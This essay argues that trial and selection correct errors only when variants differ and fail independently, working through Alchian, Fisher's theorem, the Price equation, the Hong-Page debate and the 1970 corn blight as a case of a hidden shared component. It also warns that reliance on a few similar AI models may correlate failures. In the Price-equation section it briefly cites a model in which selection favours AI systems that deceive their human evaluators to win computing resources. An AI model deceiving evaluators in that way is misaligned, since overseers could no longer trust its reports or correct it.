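# Variation and Decentralization as Preconditions for Error Correction Without Understanding

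## How trial and selection correct errors that nobody understands

Error correction without understanding is the removal of mistakes from a population without any participant needing to know what the mistakes were. The population may consist of organisms, firms, crop varieties, laws or pieces of software. Its members differ, and those that do better grow or are imitated while the others shrink. After enough rounds, most of the population behaves in a way that suits its circumstances, even if nobody in it can explain why. Biologists describe natural selection in these terms, and social scientists have applied the same reasoning to markets and to federations of self-governing states. The subject now matters in practice because firms and governments are handing decisions to a small number of foundation models, large AI models that a developer trains once and many products share. Because the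 process relies on differences between decision-makers, it may stop working when they become copies of one another.

### Alchian's blind economy

The economic version of the argument began with the problem that firms cannot choose actions by maximizing profit when they cannot foresee which of several possible outcomes each action will have. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) proposed that economists need not assume that firms maximize anything. A firm survives if it makes a profit, whether the profit came from reasoning, habit or luck.

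He illustrates this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago, each picking a road at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, and soon the only cars still moving are on that road. Their drivers were lucky, though an onlooker might call them wise. If somebody then moves the fuel to another road, the moving cars run out, the cars stranded on the other road start again, and the traffic pattern changes although no driver has changed course.

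Suppose a thousand drivers choose among ten roads, only one of which has fuel. If each driver picks independently at random, about a hundred take the road with fuel, and the chance that none do is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, which is less than one in 10^45. If all thousand instead follow one leader who picks at random, the expected number of cars that get through is still a hundred (one chance in ten of a thousand), but nine times out of ten nobody gets through. Even a convoy that guessed right stops once the fuel moves to another road, because it has no car there.

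Alchian's remarks on wages provide an example closer to real firms. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he doesn't adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labor for their capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The industry's average ratio of labor to capital falls, much as textbook theory predicts, even though no manager adjusted his workforce.

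A single firm experimenting alone would struggle to get the same result. It would have to compare each trial with the alternatives, and every step toward the best practice would have to be an improvement. Alchian pictured a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Comparing trials also fails in a changing environment, because this year's result and last year's come from different conditions. Many firms trying different things at once can find a workable practice that none of them could have reached alone.

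Survival is poor evidence of skill, though. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the loser of the first toss draws level. Alchian wrote that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand. (The usual formula for a fair coin, in which a pair outlasts N tosses with a probability of about √(2/πN), gives closer to eighty and eight, but his point still holds.) Likewise, if enough companies start at the same time, one may last a century by chance.

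### Variation, selection, retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the process a general form in 1960 and applied it to the growth of knowledge. Variation supplies candidates, and nobody needs to know beforehand which of them will work. Selection lets the better performers grow and the worse ones shrink. Retention keeps and copies what selection favored, so the next round starts from there. In economics, Alchian had already compared innovation to mutation, positive profits to natural selection, and imitation to heredity. He also stressed that selection works only on what somebody has tried, so the best performer may still perform poorly.

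The economist Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the translation of a lecture he gave in 1968, points out that it would be absurd to hold a sporting event or an examination if the organizers already knew who would win. Competition between firms is useful for the same reason. It reveals facts about costs, wants and skills that no planner has, and many of the people who have this knowledge could not write it down for a government agency. Where competition is worth having, nobody knows in advance what there is to find, so Hayek concluded that nobody can measure how much of it competition has found. One can only compare societies that use competition with societies that don't. He thought that, historically, the societies that used it had done better, though he conceded that the procedure is expensive.

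His premise also supports an objection. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that because innovation has inherently unpredictable consequences, its benefit to the public is ambiguous. A market removes what loses money. That includes some harmful things, but many others are profitable, and trial and selection will not correct those.

### Variation, independence and decentralization

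Variation, decentralization and independence are separate properties, though people who praise markets or federations for their diversity tend to conflate them. The roads out of Chicago illustrate the differences. *Variation* means differences between the versions in use at the same time. A single dispatcher who sends a hundred cars down each of the ten roads produces as much variation as a thousand drivers who choose for themselves. *Decentralization* means that many separate parties have the authority to try, refuse or drop a variant. It does not guarantee variation, because drivers who are free to choose may all follow the same guidebook. *Independence* is the degree to which one variant's failure leaves the others no more likely to fail. Ten roads that all cross the same bridge offer variation with very little independence, and a driver who studies the roads one at a time may never notice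 that they share the bridge.

Even if a planner can supply the variation, Hayek would say that decentralization adds knowledge, because only the managers' knowledge can affect an organization's decisions, whereas a market draws on what all its participants know. The dispatcher can spread cars only over roads she has heard of. A planner may also want to limit variation to keep control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the variety that an organization allows its parts and their alignment with its goals. A delivery company rarely gives its drivers unlimited discretion, because the freedom that helps a driver cope with a closed road also lets him depart from what the company wants. So a planner who can keep many variants has continuing reasons to reduce their number, and she can also cancel all of them in one decision.

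### What variety is good for

The most familiar benefit of variation is insurance, since some variant survives when a shock comes. Chin and colleagues attribute civilization's resilience to its many peoples and institutions, which fail for unrelated reasons, and compare it to an ecosystem in which other species absorb the decline of one. This insurance depends heavily on the variants failing independently, but nobody has to compare them or learn from them.

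Variety also lets a population find something better than what it has. Alchian remarked that if enough people bet at random, somebody will win on all eight races of the day. But blind discovery can take a very large number of attempts. With ten horses in each race, it takes about a hundred million bettors to expect one such winner, and his choices are useless the next day. A population benefits from a discovery only if others can recognize the success and copy it, and if conditions stay the same long enough for the copy to be useful.

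The remaining benefit applies within a single decision. When people pool their estimates, errors in opposite directions cancel, so no individual estimate has to be right. If a hundred people make independent, unbiased errors with a typical size of 10, their average will typically be off by about 1. But if they all share a bias of 5, the average will still be off by about 5, and adding more people with the same bias won't reduce that error.

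Failures must also be survivable, which is why Chin and colleagues care less about whether a system fails than about whether it can recover.

### Objections to the argument

Edith Penrose, an economist of the firm, attacked the biological analogy in 1952 as out of place in social matters. She later complained that Alchian's approach discarded the study of what firms are trying to do, which economists then regarded as the main strength of their analysis. Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy", which he had added because readers of a draft found it helpful. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, suspects that this reply was partly an easy way out, but his history of Alchian's paper supports Alchian on the substance. Alchian had trained in the statistics of Ronald Fisher and worked on aircraft costs at RAND, the US Air Force's research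 contractor, where he found that the standard cost curves were off by an average of 25 percent for a run of 1,000 planes. His reasoning about firms takes its logic from the physics of gases, in which molecules move erratically but the gas as a whole has a steady temperature and pressure. Such averaging explains order, but improvement also requires a rule that removes the losers, which Alchian took from natural selection as Fisher had restated it in statistical terms.

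Because the argument is statistical, it applies to a population of AI systems if and only if that population meets its conditions. An argument based on similarities between firms and organisms would have to be defended again for each new kind of system.

Sidney Winter based his 1964 objection on one of those conditions, that selection can raise the share of good behavior only if the firms that profited from it keep behaving that way. If firms drew a new pricing rule at random every January, those with a good rule would grow during the year, but their growth would not make good rules more common the next year. Levallois reports that Penrose, Winter and later Geoffrey Hodgson all thought it a serious weakness that Alchian didn't say what plays the part of genes in a firm. Alchian's account of imitation partly answers them. In his view, conventional markups, accounting ratios and advertising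 policies are codified copies of past success, and they hold behavior steady even when the people who follow them can't justify them. But a firm that copies a successful rival may copy the wrong thing, so whether good behavior persists has to be checked case by case.

AI makes retaining what works easier in one way and harder in another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a developer can replicate an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas human expertise takes years of training and can't be copied directly. But the developer can also change a system that people already rely on. Chin and colleagues cite Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD, who reported in 2026 that her team was getting worse results from Anthropic's model Claude after an update, for the same human effort. A firm that had chosen Claude for its past results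 would no longer have been using the system it chose.

Economists also disagree about how much selection can achieve. Milton Friedman used the survival argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit, and Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, likewise hold that markets "adopt" the firms that fit best. Alchian was more cautious, writing that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting firms to converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen. He also noticed that imitation makes the survivors resemble one another. In Fisher's theory of natural selection, too, selection uses up the variation it acts on and stops when none is left. This loss of variation does no harm while conditions stay the same, but it leaves a population without alternatives when they change.

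### The claim about AI

Kulveit and colleagues observe that societies have long had a crude protection against their worst ideas, because a practice that badly damaged a community tended to vanish when that community lost out to others. They expect this protection to weaken as economies, cultures and states depend less on human participants, and they fear most that these systems will drift from human interests "in a correlated way". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios and argues that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But correlated failure is a concern wherever many decisions already rest on a few systems, even if that progress is interrupted.

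Chin and colleagues state the claim as it applies to error correction. Human decision-makers made scattered mistakes for unrelated reasons. As they hand their decisions to a handful of similar models trained on overlapping data, they replace those mistakes with "the shared mistakes of a few systems". As evidence of concentration, Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the enterprise market for access to language models by late 2025.

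They present this as a loss of "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. His law, published in 1956, holds that a system can keep its results within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances its environment can produce. A heating system that is too weak for a blizzard can't keep a room at the right temperature during one, no matter how good its thermostat is.

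Ashby's law alone does not support the conclusion, because it concerns the range of responses, and a single model may have a wider range than the staff it replaces. But the model's copies are not independent, so a flaw that misleads one office will mislead every office that uses it. The claim also assumes that human mistakes were independent, though people copy each other's errors too, as Alchian's example of conventional markups illustrates. Whether different companies' models fail on the same cases is an empirical question.

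One of the cases in the same paper looks more like correction. Klarna, a payments company, had an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Service on unusual cases later got worse, the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company went back to hiring people. Only one firm had made this mistake, it could see the result, and there were still people to hire. If every company had made the same switch at the same time with the same model, customers would have had no better service to compare Klarna's with.

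An outside assessor can check whether these conditions hold without being able to judge the decisions themselves. Alchian's economist knew which road had fuel, but the assessor of a system that nobody understands has no such knowledge, and on Hayek's reasoning there would be little point in the trials if she did. She can still count the approaches in use and how many people follow each, look for a component that they all depend on, ask who has the authority to change course, and find out whether news of failures reaches anyone who might act on it. She can find the answers in contracts, supplier lists, market shares, and records of who entered and who gave up. If the conditions hold, she has learned that mistakes tend to be removed, but not that the decisions are good. If the conditions fail, mistakes will tend to stay until somebody understands them well enough to remove them on purpose.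 She is most likely to misjudge independence, because a shared component can go unnoticed until it fails, as it did for American corn growers in the blight of 1970.

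## How much variation selection needs

How many approaches are enough depends on what the variety is for. Ten overlapping variants can be as useful as nearly four independent ones for finding a better practice, but less useful than two for averaging out mistakes. Both figures come from short formulas whose only inputs are the number of variants, how much they differ and how strongly their results correlate.

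### Selection and variance

In 1930 Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In words, selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. Fitness here means a growth factor, a member's size after one round divided by its size before. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version for separate rounds without mutation:

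gain in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Three firms with equal market shares and growth factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have an average growth factor of 1.0 and a variance of (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or 0.0067. After one round their shares are 30, 33.3 and 36.7 percent, so the average growth factor is now 1.0067. The rise equals the variance exactly because the starting average was 1. No firm has improved, but the best one now has more of the market. If the growth factors had been 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, the spread would have been a tenth as wide and the gain a hundredth as large.

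Selection also uses up the variance. If the three firms keep their growth factors, the best one has 66 percent of the market after ten rounds, and the variance has fallen to 0.0042. After fifty rounds it has 99 percent, and the variance is about 0.00009. The average growth factor can approach 1.1 but can't pass it. If a newcomer with a growth factor of 1.2 then took 1 percent of the market, the variance would more than double. *The signs of change in economic evolution* (Andersen and Holm, 2014) describes variance as the fuel of selection, which runs out unless innovation supplies more. In a market, much of the new variance has to come from new firms.

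In the early 1970s George Price, a chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, found an equation that covers any trait. In words, a trait's average changes partly because members with more of it grow faster or slower than the rest, and partly because the members themselves change. If z is the trait and w is a member's growth relative to the average, then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

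The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the effect of selection. It equals the variance of the trait times the slope of a straight line fitted to growth against the trait. E(wΔz) is the effect of learning, innovation or faulty copying within members. Suppose banks' loan losses have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each extra point of losses lowers a bank's relative growth by 0.01. The variance is 4, so selection lowers the average loss rate by 0.04 points per round. If growth doesn't depend on losses, perhaps because they take years to appear, the slope is zero and selection doesn't change the average, however much the banks differ. If careless lenders grow faster, selection raises the average loss rate. In Harris's example of such misdirected selection, if an AI system can win computing resources by deceiving its human evaluators as well as by being capable, selection favors both traits.

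Some theorists consider Price's equation empty. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that critics compared it to a footballer's statement that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but he thinks it is useful because it defines selection without assuming anything about genes, so people can apply the same definition to organisms and firms.

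Economists can use the identity to check how much of an industry's progress is due to selection. *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) had already applied Fisher's result to competing firms. Andersen and Holm report that when researchers split productivity growth into these parts, selection often accounts for a fairly small share, and changes within firms matter a great deal. In biology, by contrast, changes within lineages are many times smaller than the effects of selection. Andersen and Holm suspect that some of the learning inside firms is an indirect effect of selection, since managers respond to the pressure. Still, an industry can improve quickly while selection is weak, so its progress is poor evidence that selection works. Andersen and Holm also warn against watching only the average, because selection against outliers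 can shrink the variance without changing the average.

### Picking the best of several variants

The more variants a population tries, the better its best one is likely to be, but each further improvement takes many more tries. If the variants are independent and their quality follows a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.51. Going from ten variants to a hundred therefore improves the best variant about as much as going from two to ten.

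Correlation between variants reduces these gains. If every pair has a correlation of r, we can split each variant's quality into a part that all of them share, which accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and a part of its own. Picking the best variant improves only the second part, so the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.6 this factor is 0.63, and the expected best of ten variants is 0.97 standard deviations above the mean, which is between the values for three independent variants (0.85) and four (1.03).

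All of this assumes the selector can recognize the best variant. If the selector's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the gain is half as large.

### Pooling and the effective number

When people average the variants' answers instead of picking one, correlation does more damage. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would be just as accurate. To derive it, suppose that n estimates each have an error variance of 1 and that every pair has a correlation of r. The n variances contribute n/n² to the variance of the average, and the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contribute n(n − 1)r/n². Together they come to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of 1/m, and the two variances are equal when m is:

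effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten estimates with r = 0.6 have an effective number of 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more estimates barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here. The hundred people in the earlier example, who each made errors of 10 and shared a bias of 5, fit the same formula if we treat the bias as a random draw. The bias accounts for 25 of the total error variance of 125, so r is 0.2 and their effective number is about five.

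| Variants | Correlation r | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Independent variants with the same expected best | Effective number for averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.54 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.38 | about 7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 3 to 4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.24 | about 50 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.59 | about 11 | 1.7 |

A large population of similar variants can therefore still be a good place to look for improvements, even when its average is hardly more reliable than one member. The row of the table that applies to a real population depends on r. Researchers can't infer r from the number of brands or suppliers, so they have to measure it, as some have done for AI models.

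### Joint failure

A hospital with backup generators may need only one of them to work, so the important figure is how often they all fail at once. If each of five generators independently fails in 10 percent of periods, all five fail together with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 periods.

Suppose instead that a fifth of each generator's failures come from bad fuel in a tank that supplies all five. The tank alone then stops all the generators in 2 percent of periods. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. It makes a total blackout about 2,000 times as frequent as it would be if the five failed independently. Two independent generators would give better protection, since they would fail together in only 1 percent of periods. A sixth generator on the same tank would hardly help, but if cleaner fuel cut the tank's share of each generator's failures from a fifth to a fiftieth,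 blackouts would be about ten times rarer.

The failures of any two of the five generators on the shared tank have a correlation of only about 0.18. The five are equivalent to 2.9 independent generators under the averaging formula, but they protect against a blackout less well than two independent generators would. An assessor who measures only correlations between pairs will be too optimistic about the worst case.

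### Insurance in ecosystems

Ecologists have studied this kind of protection in communities of plants, animals and microbes. In 1999 Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau proposed the insurance hypothesis, which holds that more species steady an ecosystem's output in a fluctuating environment and can also raise its average. *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* describes how species that seem redundant increase when conditions suit them and make up for the decline of the dominant ones.

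The pooling formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If ten species supply equal parts of a pasture's output, and each one's yield typically varies by 20 percent from year to year, the total varies by about 6 percent if the species are independent. At r = 0.6 it varies by 16 percent, so planting ten species steadies the output only a little. This is why *Combining field experiments and predictive models*, which deals with intensively managed pastures, treats "response diversity" as a requirement for insurance. Response diversity means that species react differently to the same disturbance, so that a drought, for example, doesn't make them all wilt.

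Ecologists disagree about how well established it is that more diverse communities should cope better with varied conditions. *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* describes the effect as well established, though its size may depend on how complex the food web is. Bouvier, Venail and colleagues (2012) tested the idea on marine bacteria in *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance* and called the evidence "scarce and controversial". The arithmetic behind the effect isn't in doubt, but whether real species respond differently enough to benefit from it varies from case to case.

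### What new variants cost

At least in biology, most new variants are less fit than what they replace. Harris reviews a standard model in which fitness falls away from a peak along a bell curve and offspring differ from their parents by random steps. With a single trait, his formula implies that a population on a peak only as wide as the typical step grows at 62 percent of the peak rate, because so many offspring land on the slopes. On a peak ten times as wide, it grows at 95 percent. A population on a wide peak of height 0.7 therefore grows faster (0.67) than one on a narrow peak of height 1 (0.62). Experiments on viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call the survival of the flattest. By the same reasoning, a business practice that still works when people copy it badly may spread further than a better one that needs exact copying.

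AI systems that design their successors could change much more in one step than an organism does. Harris shows that their average fitness need not rise. He proves that it does reach the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of leaving a line of exact copies. Keeping the old version therefore makes large changes safer.

Even promising trials require giving something up now. In 1991, the organization theorist James March described this trade-off as one between exploration, the search for new possibilities, and exploitation, the refinement and use of what already works. The returns from exploration are less certain and come later, so organizations that respond to recent results tend to do too little of it. In March's simulation, members learned from an organization's official beliefs while the organization revised those beliefs by learning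 from its better-informed members. The official beliefs ended up more accurate when members adopted them more slowly, because the members' differences lasted long enough for the organization to learn from them.

Exploration is most profitable when the trials differ and many others can copy the best one. Suppose a chain of a hundred shops earns 100 per shop each year, and ten shops spend a year trying new methods that earn 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The trials cost the chain about 100 in lost earnings. If the chain then adopts the best new method, or keeps the old one when all ten are worse, the expected gain is about 5.9 per shop each year, or 590 across the chain. A single shop that paid for the same ten trials would need about seventeen years to recover the cost. If the new methods' earnings had a correlation of 0.6, the expected gain would drop to a little over 3 per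 shop.

### Diversity against ability

A population may have to accept less able members to gain variety. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, claimed that this can be worthwhile. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent searches for a high value with three fixed steps, such as 1, 4 and 11 places ahead, and moves whenever a step leads to a better point. When it gets stuck, the next agent continues from there, and the search ends when no agent can find a better point.

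With steps of up to 12 places, the ten agents who did best alone averaged 92.6 as a group, while ten random agents averaged 94.5. The best agents tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. A group stops only where every member is stuck, so this is a case of joint failure. But with twenty agents per group, the random group's lead fell from about 2 points to about 1. The agents also varied little in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Choosing at random therefore lowered a group's ability very little, whereas choosing surgeons at random would usually lower it more.

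Hong and Page proved that a large enough group of randomly chosen agents outperforms an equally large group of the best agents from a much bigger draw. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that for any lesser solution some agent can find an improvement, and that one agent is better than all the others.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because an agent could count as improving a solution by swapping it for another of equal value. The corrected version is trivial because its assumptions already guarantee that all the agents together succeed and that the best one alone does not. She illustrates this with a pool of six agents. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly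 be fifty copies of one agent. She objects that people aren't copies in this sense. Ten people painting a house probably wouldn't all paint the same wall, whereas ten copies of an algorithm would.

This is a good reason not to use the theorem for hiring people. The objection is weaker for software, where an operator can run fifty copies of the best program. The copies may still give different answers if they receive different instructions or if the program has a random element, but they share any flaws in the original.

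Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result, but disputed the explanation. Groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random groups, when they should have done better if diversity caused the random groups' success. She therefore credited randomness. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether the theorem is valid, but concedes that her point about randomization has considerable value. In a 2019 reply, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Daniel Singer defended the original explanation and argued that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity.

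Other researchers have tried to find out when diverse groups do better than groups of experts. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* finds that random groups tend to be more varied than expert groups when many search methods are available and the problem is rugged, meaning that similar solutions can have very different values. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites an experiment in which the prediction held when people guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that they give no reliable evidence of when diverse groups do better.

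The theorem therefore adds little to the arithmetic of joint failure. The simulation does illustrate a real danger, that picking the best performers one at a time may produce a group whose members all fail in the same places. How much individual ability is worth giving up to avoid this depends on the problem.

### What the formulas leave out

The three firms kept the same growth factors for fifty rounds, but real conditions change. Fisher knew that average fitness doesn't rise forever. His theorem covers only the change due to natural selection, and he later subtracted further terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding. Grafen's *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020) develops this into a model of a population that follows a moving optimum.

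The population always trails behind a moving optimum, and the lag is larger when the optimum moves faster, selection is weaker, or less new variation comes in. Grafen's formula for the lag is λτ/μ, where λ is the speed of the optimum, τ is larger when selection is weaker, and μ² is the amount of new variance that enters per unit of time. If the optimum moves twice as fast, the lag doubles, and the supply of new variance has to quadruple to bring the lag back to its original size.

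In this model too, new variance slows growth by scattering the population around its average. The scatter lowers the growth rate by μ/(2τ), and the lag lowers it by λ²/(2μ²). The sum of these losses is smallest when μ³ = 2τλ². So the best supply of new variance is zero if conditions never change, and it grows about two and a half times whenever the speed of change doubles. This result doesn't apply directly to firms or AI models, because it assumes bell curves and a single trait. But it explains how a population can have too much variation while conditions change slowly and then too little when change speeds up.

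The formulas also don't capture errors that every variant shares. If a shared defect cuts the growth factor of all three firms by 5 percent, their relative growth stays the same, and so do their market shares in every later round, so the shares don't reveal the loss. Picking the best of ten variants or averaging them doesn't remove the defect either. Hong and Page's theorem rules out such errors by assuming that some agent can always improve on an imperfect solution. A real population may have no such agent, and then people will notice the error only if they can compare the population with something outside it.

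## Finding a hidden shared component, as in the 1970 corn blight

In 1970 American farmers planted many different corn hybrids, and a new strain of a fungus damaged most of them in a single summer. The hybrids differed in the genes that breeders had selected, but most had the same cytoplasm, the material of a cell outside its nucleus. Nobody could see this similarity in the field, and anyone who counted the hybrids on sale would have thought the crop varied. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, estimates that 85 to 90 percent of that year's corn had the same cytoplasm, while other estimates start at about 80 percent.

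### How different hybrids came to share one cytoplasm

Hybrid corn seed comes from a cross between two inbred lines, which breeders have made nearly uniform through generations of self-pollination. A corn plant sheds pollen from the tassel at its top and forms kernels on ears lower down, so it can fertilize itself. To prevent this, a seed company plants the two lines in neighboring rows and pulls the tassels off one of them. The detasseled plants can then receive pollen only from the other line, so their kernels are hybrid seed. By the end of the 1930s, farmers in the Corn Belt, the main corn region of the Midwest, grew only hybrids, according to University of Wisconsin Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). Seed companies had to detassel the mother plants by hand every summer.

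Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or T cytoplasm, made this work unnecessary. Plants that have it produce no working pollen, so a company could use them as mothers without removing their tassels. Breeders knew several kinds of male-sterile cytoplasm, but according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*, they preferred the Texas kind because it didn't break down in hot weather. Farmers still needed pollen in their own fields, so breeders used father lines with a gene that restored fertility in the offspring, which still inherited their mother's cytoplasm.

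Different hybrids came to share a component through this inheritance from the mother. To convert an existing inbred line, a breeder pollinates a T-cytoplasm plant with the line's pollen, pollinates the offspring with the same line, and repeats this for several generations. Each round halves the share of nuclear genes that come from the original T plant. After seven rounds, 1 − (1/2)⁷ of the nuclear genes, or 99.2 percent, come from the inbred line on average, but the cytoplasm still comes entirely from the T plant. Breeders could convert dozens of lines this way and keep nearly all of their visible differences.

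### Why one fungus could strike them all

Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, lie in the cytoplasm and carry a few genes of their own. One such gene in T cytoplasm is *T-urf13*, which *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013) describes as a hybrid of pieces of other genes. It codes for URF13, a protein in the inner membrane of the mitochondria. *T-urf13* makes the plants male-sterile, though *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* notes that biologists haven't established exactly how. It also makes them sensitive to certain fungal toxins. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility* explains that when a molecule of the right kind binds to URF13, the protein forms pores in the membrane,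 the mitochondria lose the voltage they need to work, and the cell dies.

Southern corn leaf blight had long been a minor disease in the United States. The usual strain of its fungus, race O, does not make T-toxin, but a new strain, race T, does. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, found the toxin genes arranged identically in race T strains from widely separated places, which suggests that race T arose from a single genetic event. Corn with normal cytoplasm lacks URF13, the protein that T-toxin acts on. A seed company that wanted the protein's labor-saving effect therefore also got susceptibility to the toxin.

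### Warnings from the Philippines and the Corn Belt

Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, writes that the new strain was discovered in the Philippines in 1961. Doyle, in *Altered Harvest* (1985), a book critical of the seed industry, adds that two Philippine breeders published reports in 1962 and 1965 of severe blight on hybrids whose American parent lines had T cytoplasm, and that they had seen the damage as early as 1957.

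Two American scientists followed this up. In 1963, Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, tested the same inbred lines with both kinds of cytoplasm, but he did not use race T, so he found no difference and did not publish the result. Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid corn seed company, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no such difference in the United States. He suggested that T cytoplasm made plants a little less vigorous and that Philippine conditions exaggerated the effect.

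A different disease, yellow leaf blight, produced better evidence. In 1967 a Wisconsin seed grower showed Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the state university, corn with unfamiliar symptoms, and the following spring the disease spread through the state. Worf noticed that in the seed fields the mother plants, which had T cytoplasm, were badly blighted and the father plants were not. He and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted pairs of inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm. The lines with T cytoplasm were susceptible and their counterparts were resistant.

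In the fall of 1968 Worf advised seed producers to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed asked him, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf wrote this account in 2020, long after events had proved him right, but his paired test was sound. Doyle reports that Funk Brothers also noticed in 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable and switched its production back to an older kind.

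Race T appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. Hooker saw the symptoms that fall, but companies had already harvested the seed for 1970. In the spring he wrote that although the hybrids had many different inbred parents, "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform", so most of the crop was vulnerable to a fungus that could cause an epidemic. His paper came out in August, after the fungus had reached the Corn Belt.

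### The epidemic and its cost

In February 1970 observers reported the disease in southern Florida. By the middle of June it covered Florida and most of Mississippi, and by late August the wind had carried its spores to Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. The fungus could produce a new generation every ten days in warm, damp weather. On August 1 federal officials were still predicting a record harvest of 4.7 billion bushels. Less than three weeks later, traders at the Chicago Board of Trade exchanged 193 million bushels of corn in one day, the most in its 122 years of records.

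Most estimates of the loss are around 15 percent, but they use different baselines. Bauer compares the July forecast of 83.1 bushels an acre with a December estimate of 71.7, a drop of nearly 14 percent that he rounds to 15. The total harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of a forecast of 4.8 billion. Pataky (2020) compares 1970 with 1969 and gives a 16 percent drop in yield. Parts of the country also had a severe drought, so none of these figures measures the blight alone. Doyle's total loss of 1.02 billion bushels is more than a fifth of the forecast and doesn't fit his own figure of 15 percent. Shike writes that the disease "ravaged" a quarter of the crop, which may include fields that still produced a harvest.

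Farmers lost about $1 billion, but the losses were uneven. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, and many fields were nearly a total loss, while northern states had better yields than usual.

The loss was also much smaller than the share of the crop at risk. Bauer writes that an epidemic needs a susceptible plant, a virulent fungus and suitable weather, and the western Corn Belt lacked the third because the drought held the fungus back. A component's share limits how much of a crop one cause can reach, but the actual damage also depends on other conditions, such as the weather. The weather was the main reason growers didn't lose more in 1970, since most of their hybrids had no protection of their own.

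### The repair

By late summer, Pataky reports, corn pathologists had identified the cause and a likely remedy through experiments. Plants with normal cytoplasm resisted race T, so companies could return to using them and hire people to pull tassels again.

Seed companies could replace T cytoplasm quickly because they still had seed stock with normal cytoplasm. A male-sterile line can't pollinate itself, so breeders multiply it with pollen from a fertile twin, which has the same nuclear genes but normal cytoplasm. Companies had needed these twins to produce T-cytoplasm seed, and could now use them to switch to normal cytoplasm while keeping the nuclear genes that gave each hybrid its yield.

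Several companies grew extra seed in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but Doyle says that by the spring of 1971 they had enough new resistant seed for only 23 percent of the crop. Shike's figure is about half the crop, but it includes partially resistant seed. Companies sold susceptible seed in states where the blight had done little damage, and a mix of susceptible and resistant seed elsewhere. Some Illinois farmers could get resistant seed for only a quarter of their land, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload of it.

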